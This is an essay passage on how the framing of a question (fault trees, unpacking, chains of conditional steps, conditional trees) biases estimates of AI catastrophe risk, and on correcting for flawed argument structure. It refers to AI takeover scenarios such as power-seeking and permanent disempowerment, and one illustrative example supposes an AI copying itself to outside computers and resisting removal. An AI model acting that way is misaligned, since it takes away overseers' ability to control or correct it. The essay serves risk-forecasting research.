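Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations. People might fail to think of unlisted causes (availability), assign an unlisted cause to a remaining branch (ambiguity), or trust the tree's author to have listed everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow observed separately which causes people thought of and where they put them, and varied how believable the story behind the tree was. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind and that ambiguity could make the problem worse.

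Readers of an argument about AI are in a similar position, except that nobody has a full tree to compare with the shortened one. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter warned that an author can lower the estimated risk from misaligned AI by defining it narrowly, which moves some dangers into the broader category of AI risk in general. This is harmless if readers also see an estimate for the broader category, but if they don't, the car experiment suggests they will add back too little of what the definition removed.

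Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to a tree made little difference, whether they added it throughout or only to some branches. But splitting one branch into two raised its perceived importance. Describing a danger at greater length may therefore change an estimate less than splitting it into two items.

### Unpacking an event into cases

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned results like these into a general account, support theory, in 1994. It starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description, or hypothesis, has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

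P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where *s* is support. If someone unpacks A into separate cases, A₁ and A₂, the theory predicts that the support for the cases will add up to at least the support for the original description:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one of their experiments, some people put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73% for the same set of deaths. The higher number was closer to the truth, since more than nine in ten American deaths were natural, but the theory predicts an increase whether or not the first answer was too low.

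Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone's support is 10 for "AI causes a catastrophe" and 90 for "it doesn't", so their p(doom) is 10%. If a writer then describes three routes to catastrophe, each with a support of 6, the total support for catastrophe rises to 18 and its judged probability to 18/108, or 17%. If another writer then splits survival into several ways of coping, and this doubles its support to 180, the judged probability of catastrophe falls to 9%. Neither list gives the person new information about AI unless it mentions something they had not considered.

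The formula also predicts that P(A rather than B) and P(B rather than A) will add up to 100%. Asking for the chance of survival instead of catastrophe should therefore change people's estimates little, while listing cases on only one side could change them a lot. This fits the contrast between Carlsmith's positive versions, which only reversed his premises, and Soares's separate list of conditions for survival.

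Unpacking can also lower estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged death from disease less likely when the question listed pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis "or any other disease" than when it simply said disease. Unusual examples can draw attention away from common ones. A list of unusual ways for AI to kill everyone could similarly lower a reader's estimate, even if it ended with a catch-all.

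### Judging several events at once

Maya Bar-Hillel tested how people judge ANDs and ORs in 1973, using bags of colored marbles. In one comparison, people could bet on either of these events:

- drawing a red marble once from a bag that is half red
- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time

Most people chose the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9⁷, or 48%. In another comparison, the alternative to the 50% bet was drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red. Most people preferred the 50% bet, although the alternative wins 52% of the time. They overestimated the chance of succeeding on all seven draws and underestimated the chance of succeeding on at least one, perhaps because they started from the 90% or 10% chance for a single draw and didn't adjust it far enough.

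Describing a chain as a story can make the overestimate worse. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the probability of one of two events. The first was a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year, and the second was a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The second can't be more likely than the first, but the typical estimates were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break in relations that they may not have thought of themselves.

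Together, these experiments suggest that a writer can raise or lower an estimate by choosing what to list. Listing routes to catastrophe should raise it, because people asked for a single overall probability underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, and because they give more weight to possibilities they can see. Listing the steps that catastrophe requires and multiplying their probabilities should lower it, because people asked for a single overall probability overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Reluctance to assign high probabilities to the steps would lower it further.

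Some of these changes are improvements. Bar-Hillel's bettors would have done better if they had multiplied. Garfinkel's surprise at his 0.4% therefore doesn't show that the product was too low, because his instinctive estimate of a couple of percent could have overestimated the chance that all the steps would happen.

We can't tell from the marble experiments which is more likely for AI. Bar-Hillel told people what was in each bag, so multiplying the probabilities was certain to give the right answer. With an AI catastrophe, people have to guess the probability of each step, and those guesses could be less accurate than their estimate of the overall probability.

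### Whether breaking up a question improves accuracy

Forecasters often recommend decomposition for ordinary quantities. Someone who doesn't know how many hairdressers work in a country of 60 million people can assume that each person gets six haircuts a year and each hairdresser gives 2,400, which implies 150,000 hairdressers. The method works here because people know more about haircuts than about employment statistics.

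In his 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, Donald MacGregor recommended breaking a question up mainly when the answer is very uncertain, as it is for quantities in the millions or in unfamiliar units. He based much of this advice on a 1994 study he wrote with Scott Armstrong. They reanalyzed 15 problems from earlier research and found that multiplying components improved accuracy on the nine with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on the other six. Their new experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates, had similar results, and decomposition often made people less accurate on the less uncertain problems.

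In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin asked people for probability distributions for unknown quantities, which is harder than giving only a best guess. People estimated the quantities either directly or by way of components. Decomposition made them neither more accurate nor better calibrated. When people are well calibrated, the true value falls inside their 90% ranges about 90% of the time. The result is a warning for chain estimates because the probabilities in them are also judgments of uncertainty.

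MacGregor also warned that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster's estimate for each of six steps is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. If all six estimates are too low, the product is off by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. A direct guess that is off by a factor of five would be worse than the product with independent errors but better than the product with all six estimates too low.

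The probability of an AI catastrophe is clearly uncertain enough to meet MacGregor's first condition, given how widely Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed. It's much less clear that the steps are easier to judge than the whole. For the early steps, forecasters can look at what AI systems can do, what companies spend and how often models misbehave. They have no comparable evidence for the chance that humanity loses control after a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who is gloomy or cheerful by temperament may also lean the same way on every step. Decomposition probably helps most with the early steps, but the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about the late ones.

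MacGregor advised using several methods and combining the results. For AI, a forecaster could make a direct estimate before seeing any premises, work through a chain on another day, and investigate any large gap between the two. Averaging them would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken view of AI that shaped both estimates. Experienced forecasters do like quantitative models, according to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, but they mostly use them on questions that resolve soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes.

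### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has used conditional probabilities for a different purpose. Its conditional trees, published in 2024, look for early events that would change people's minds about AI risk. A chain multiplies the probabilities along one path, but a conditional tree keeps both branches at every fork:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event)

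Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% and thinks there is a 20% chance that, by 2030, an AI system copies itself to outside computers and resists removal. She would raise her estimate to 15% if this happened and lower it to 2.5% if it didn't. Her numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. If she had said 15% and 4%, the weighted average would be 6.2%, and she would have to revise at least one of her estimates. A chain of conditional steps is the special case in which the second term is zero, because catastrophe is assumed to be impossible unless the step happens.

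The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. That ratio is very rough because only eight people judged the questions. It also measures how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will.

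The method is better suited to explaining disagreements than to producing a total. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another of the institute's projects, which brought together 22 people who were either concerned or skeptical about AI risk. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The concerned group mostly named questions about alignment and alignment research as the ones that would change their minds, while the skeptics mostly named the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, though much debated, would not have changed either group's views much.

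The lists overlapped so little that settling one group's main questions would often not change the other group's views. This is a problem when everyone fills in the same chain. Carlsmith's third premise concerns the difficulty of alignment, which mattered most to the concerned group, but a skeptic could give it a high probability and remain a skeptic. The superforecasters gave that premise 58%, against Carlsmith's 40%, and still ended with a lower total.

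The two camps' views were also closer over longer periods. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe may therefore be about timing. A chain of conditional steps with a fixed deadline can hide this.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to estimate AI risk either directly or step by step, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The case that multiplying conditional steps lowers estimates of AI risk therefore rests on a few reviewers who compared their direct estimates with the products of their own step probabilities, one small online survey, and laboratory results about cars, deaths and marbles.

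The experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could ask one group for the probability that power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070, and ask other groups the same question as a chain of three, six or twelve steps. Another group could see a list of routes to disempowerment, and another a list of ways to avoid it. Participants should answer before seeing anyone else's numbers, and those in the chain groups shouldn't see the product of their answers until they have finished.

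Such an experiment would show how much the format changes people's estimates, but not which format produces more accurate ones. To test accuracy, researchers would have to repeat it with events that need several steps and resolve within a year or two, such as a government proposing, passing and enforcing a particular AI law.

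## Allowing for a wrong structure

A forecaster makes a structural error by listing the wrong steps or connecting them incorrectly. Accurate probabilities for those steps can't correct the error.

### Five ways to misbuild a chain

A chain of conditional steps can leave out a route to catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 2% chance that misaligned AI seizes power, and calls this the total risk of losing control to AI. People could also lose control by handing decisions to obedient, useful systems until they can no longer take those decisions back. If that has a 3% chance, and the two never happen together, the total risk is 5%.

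The chain can also include a step that catastrophe doesn't require, such as "a company releases the AI to the public". An AI that only the company's staff use could still cause a catastrophe. Suppose release has a 60% chance and leads to catastrophe 5% of the time, while an unreleased AI causes one 2% of the time. The chain gives 3%, but the total is 3.8%.

Steps overlap when they describe nearly the same event, such as "the AI conceals its aims from testers" and "testing fails to reveal the AI's aims." If the first happens, so does the second, so the second should get 100%. A forecaster who gives the first step 40% should therefore get 40% for the two together, but one who gives each step 40% gets 16%. Harms accused Adelstein of a similar mistake with his two alignment steps.

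Some steps are too vague to be true or false. "AI gets out of control" could mean that a system ignores some commands, or that no government could shut it down. If the weak version has a 60% chance and leads to catastrophe 8% of the time, and the strong version has a 5% chance and leads to catastrophe 96% of the time, either reading gives a 4.8% chance of catastrophe. But a forecaster who uses the strong version to estimate this step and the weak version to estimate the next gets 0.4%, and one who does the reverse gets 58%.

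Finally, a chain runs through its steps once, but real events can feed back on each other. One company's risky release may push its rivals to cut their safety testing, which pushes the first company to cut its own. If this race goes three rounds, with a 2%, 4% and then 8% risk of disaster, the total risk is about 13%, but a chain that models only the first round will include only 2%. Feedback can also lower the risk, as when each accident leads to tighter rules. A forecaster can account for feedback by giving every year its own steps, but a ten-year forecast then needs ten times as many probabilities.

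A missing route or an unnecessary step makes the estimated risk of catastrophe too low, while vagueness and feedback can push it in either direction. Forecasters can fix vague or overlapping steps by rewriting them, but this won't reveal a route nobody has thought of. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues doubted that an accident tree could ever be complete.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

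Forecasters can't correct an error they haven't found, but they can allow for the chance that there is one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to do this. They pointed out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given its probability *if the report's argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

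P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), which in this example is one in a billion. Suppose its argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000 even if there is a flaw. The second term is then about one in a million, so the overall probability is about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. A report that calls a disaster impossible has the same problem, because it means only that P(X | A) is zero.

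An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age, because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody knew about yet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

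For an AI chain, the theory might be that capable systems tend to seek power. The model is the list of steps, so structural errors are failures of the model. The calculation is usually a short multiplication, so it's the easiest part for readers to check.

Ord and colleagues also looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted only about 6 in 100,000. But a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Retractions give only a minimum for the number of flawed papers, because many stay in print. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even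 with lives at stake. Ord and colleagues thought 1 error per 1,000 simple calculations was a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

None of these figures measures how often a forecast about a new technology has the wrong structure. Most biomedical papers report something their authors observed, and other researchers can repeat the work. Researchers can't check chain estimates this way because no AI catastrophe has happened, so these estimates probably have serious flaws much more often than 1 time in 1,000.

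### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York in 2000, some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the chance at under 2 in a billion per year. The analysis relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. If these produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see the results.

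The analysis needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Most errors might be harmless, but the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million for errors to add less than 2 in a billion to the risk.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that physicists had missed a reason why the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such disasters destroyed most planets, everyone able to consider the question would live on a planet that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original figure.

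The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, raised a similar fear about tiny black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against it, each of which still applies if the earlier ones fail:

- The black holes should evaporate almost immediately.
- If they don't, they should keep any electric charge they have. The Earth would then have trapped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, apparently without harm.
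- If that is wrong too, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far higher.

Ord and colleagues worked out how reliable the safety argument had to be. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows at most a 1 in 6.5 million chance of disaster. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without a substantial argument.

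### Two corrections for AI

The same formula works for AI, where the probabilities are much higher. Suppose a chain gives a 1% chance of catastrophe. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the chain is misbuilt, and that the risk is 20% if it is:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.9% + 2.0% = 2.9%

More than two-thirds of the new total comes from the possibility that the chain is wrong. The table shows how the total depends on the two added numbers:

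| Chance the 1% chain is misbuilt | Risk if misbuilt: 0.1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 15.7% |

A forecaster can also work backwards. Suppose a chain gives 0.4%, as the 2043 estimate did for transformative AI, and the probability would be 30% under a better structure. If *p* is the chance that the original structure is right, the total stays below 1% only if:

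0.4% × *p* + 30% × (1 − *p*) < 1%

This requires *p* to be above 29/29.6, or about 98%. Someone who is 90% sure of the structure, which sounds confident, should report 3.4%.

The correction makes less proportional difference to higher estimates. If a chain that gives 5% again has a 10% chance of being misbuilt, and the risk is 20% if it is, the estimate rises only to 6.5%. This increase is about the same as the extra percentage point or two that Carlsmith allowed for catastrophes outside his premises. The correction lowers very high estimates, so someone whose reasoning gives a 98% chance of catastrophe should report about 90%.

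### Catch-all branches and the 2026 failure-mode analysis

The simplest remedy for a missing route is to add a catch-all probability for every route the chain omits to the chain's product. This won't fix overlapping or vague steps, which make the product wrong. A forecaster who adds a catch-all should exclude missing routes when estimating the chance that the chain is misbuilt, to avoid counting them twice. People tend to make catch-alls too small, as the mechanics did with the car that wouldn't start.

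Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of possible failures published in October 2026, put a term of this kind in their main equation. They consider three outcomes existential: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence. They then define a large-scale catastrophe involving AI, and separate the outcomes that include it from those that don't:

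P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens. The last term covers outcomes that happen without the catastrophe, such as a gradual, irreversible handover of decisions to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who drops this term must explicitly assume it is zero. Carlsmith's chain would miss a gradual loss of control that did little damage, because his fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion in damage.

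The paper gives no numbers, so suppose for illustration that the catastrophe has a 10% chance and Q is 80%, which makes the first term 2%. If the last term is 3%, most of the risk comes from routes that don't involve the catastrophe, and a forecaster who spent months refining the 10% and the 80% would have been working on the smaller part. The equation covers every route, because every outcome either includes the catastrophe or doesn't, but it doesn't help estimate the last term.

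Sienicki and Sienicki also object to multiplying an AI's capability, autonomy, access to tools and other properties as if catastrophe required all of them. A zero for any property would make the risk zero, but an AI with no autonomy could still help a person who wants to do harm.

They also warn against judging safety measures by Q alone. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, made up of 8 percentage points for milder disasters, 5% of which become existential, and 2 for severe ones, half of which do. The first term is then 1.4%, and Q, the chance of recovering from a catastrophe, is 86%. A measure that prevents all the milder disasters makes humanity safer by cutting the first term to 1%, but it lowers Q to 50% because only severe disasters remain.

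### Averaging several chains

Several people could instead build their own chains independently and average the results. This offers some protection against every kind of structural error because different people may make different mistakes. If three chains give 1%, 4% and 25%, their ordinary mean is 10%. Someone who finds the 25% chain implausible could give it a weight of 10% and divide the rest equally between the other two, which lowers the average to about 4.8%.

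Weather forecasters can choose the weights by how well each model has predicted the weather so far, a method called Bayesian model averaging. Jackson and colleagues think a similar approach may be the most defensible way to model AI risk. But AI risk models have no such record, so their weights would be a matter of opinion. Comparing the chains may be more useful, since whoever built the 1% chain can then consider adding any route that only the 25% chain includes.

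Engineers have made such comparisons for systems they could inspect. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams analyzed the same backup water supply at the Grohnde reactor in Germany and compared their results. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar project with seven teams. AI forecasters have no plant to inspect, so they would find it harder to tell whose structure was right.

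A second argument can also serve as a backup, as in the LHC case, if it would show by itself that the risk is low. Littlewood and Wright, who study software reliability, compare this to running two different versions of a program so that the system works if either one does. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. But if half of each argument's flaws come from a shared cause, the formula for two reactor pumps gives about 5%. People who estimate AI risk have often read the same reports, so they may well share mistakes. For more than a century, physicists were overconfident about their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though many separate research groups were measuring them.

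Backup arguments could also help AI developers show that a system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), researchers examined part of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Every claim in that part had to be true, and they expected high confidence to be very hard to reach even for single claims. They suggested that several different sub-arguments might do better.

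### Checking against something outside the chain

Comparing the chain with a direct estimate can also expose a structural error, because a direct estimate doesn't automatically share the list's omissions.

Forecasters can also estimate the risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, but the estimate depends largely on which class they choose. Technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity and computers, have never destroyed humanity, which suggests a low risk. Colonial conquests, in which a better-armed group often took power from a larger one, suggest a much higher risk.

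Even the reassuring class doesn't support a very low estimate. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened in *n* tries, gives 1/(*n* + 2). If there have been 20 such technologies, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%. The record is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, nobody would be here to count a technology that had killed everyone.

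### Objections to the correction

Nobody has data on how often chains of steps about AI have the wrong structure, so the 10% in the first example is a guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a similar complaint by citing the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it, also without large statistical trials to rely on. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities because they can't avoid making a choice. This justifies using a rough number, but not any particular one. Still, leaving out the correction amounts to assuming a 0% chance of a structural error, which is harder to defend than 10%.

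The risk assigned to the case where the chain is misbuilt is more troublesome, because it can assume the conclusion. Suppose a chain gives a 1% risk and has a 10% chance of being misbuilt. A pessimist who assumes a 50% risk if it is misbuilt will report a total of 5.9%. Five percentage points of that total come from the 50% assumption, which may simply be what the pessimist believed before seeing the chain. A bad argument for safety doesn't make something dangerous, so the pessimist must justify the 50% separately. Forecasters should therefore report the two parts of the total separately, so that readers can replace the part they doubt.

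A structural error can also make a chain overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this, but point out that almost any alternative to an extremely low estimate is higher. If a chain gives 1% and there is a 10% chance that its structure is wrong, the corrected estimate must be between 0.9% and 10.9%, so it can rise much further than it can fall. If a chain gives 50% with the same chance of error, the range is 45% to 55%, and the forecaster has no general reason to adjust upwards.

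Very low probabilities can be right, but they are hard to justify when forecasters don't know how many routes to AI catastrophe there are. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes a common view that people who lack confidence in a model should avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. Yudkowsky once wrote that he couldn't make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. The essay *Advancing Certainty* quotes him and argues that such fear of overconfidence leads people to overcorrect. Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery if very low probabilities were never right, but the organizers of a lottery know how many tickets there are.

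Ord and colleagues also applied their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the 10% chance that they are right raises the probability to about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

These objections leave a limit on how low an estimate can credibly go. The total can't be lower than the chance that the chain's structure is wrong multiplied by the risk if it is. A forecaster who reports a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but thinks the risk would be 10% if the structure were wrong, must be at least 99% sure that it's right. Assigning lower probabilities to the steps doesn't relax this requirement, and adding steps creates more places for a mistake.
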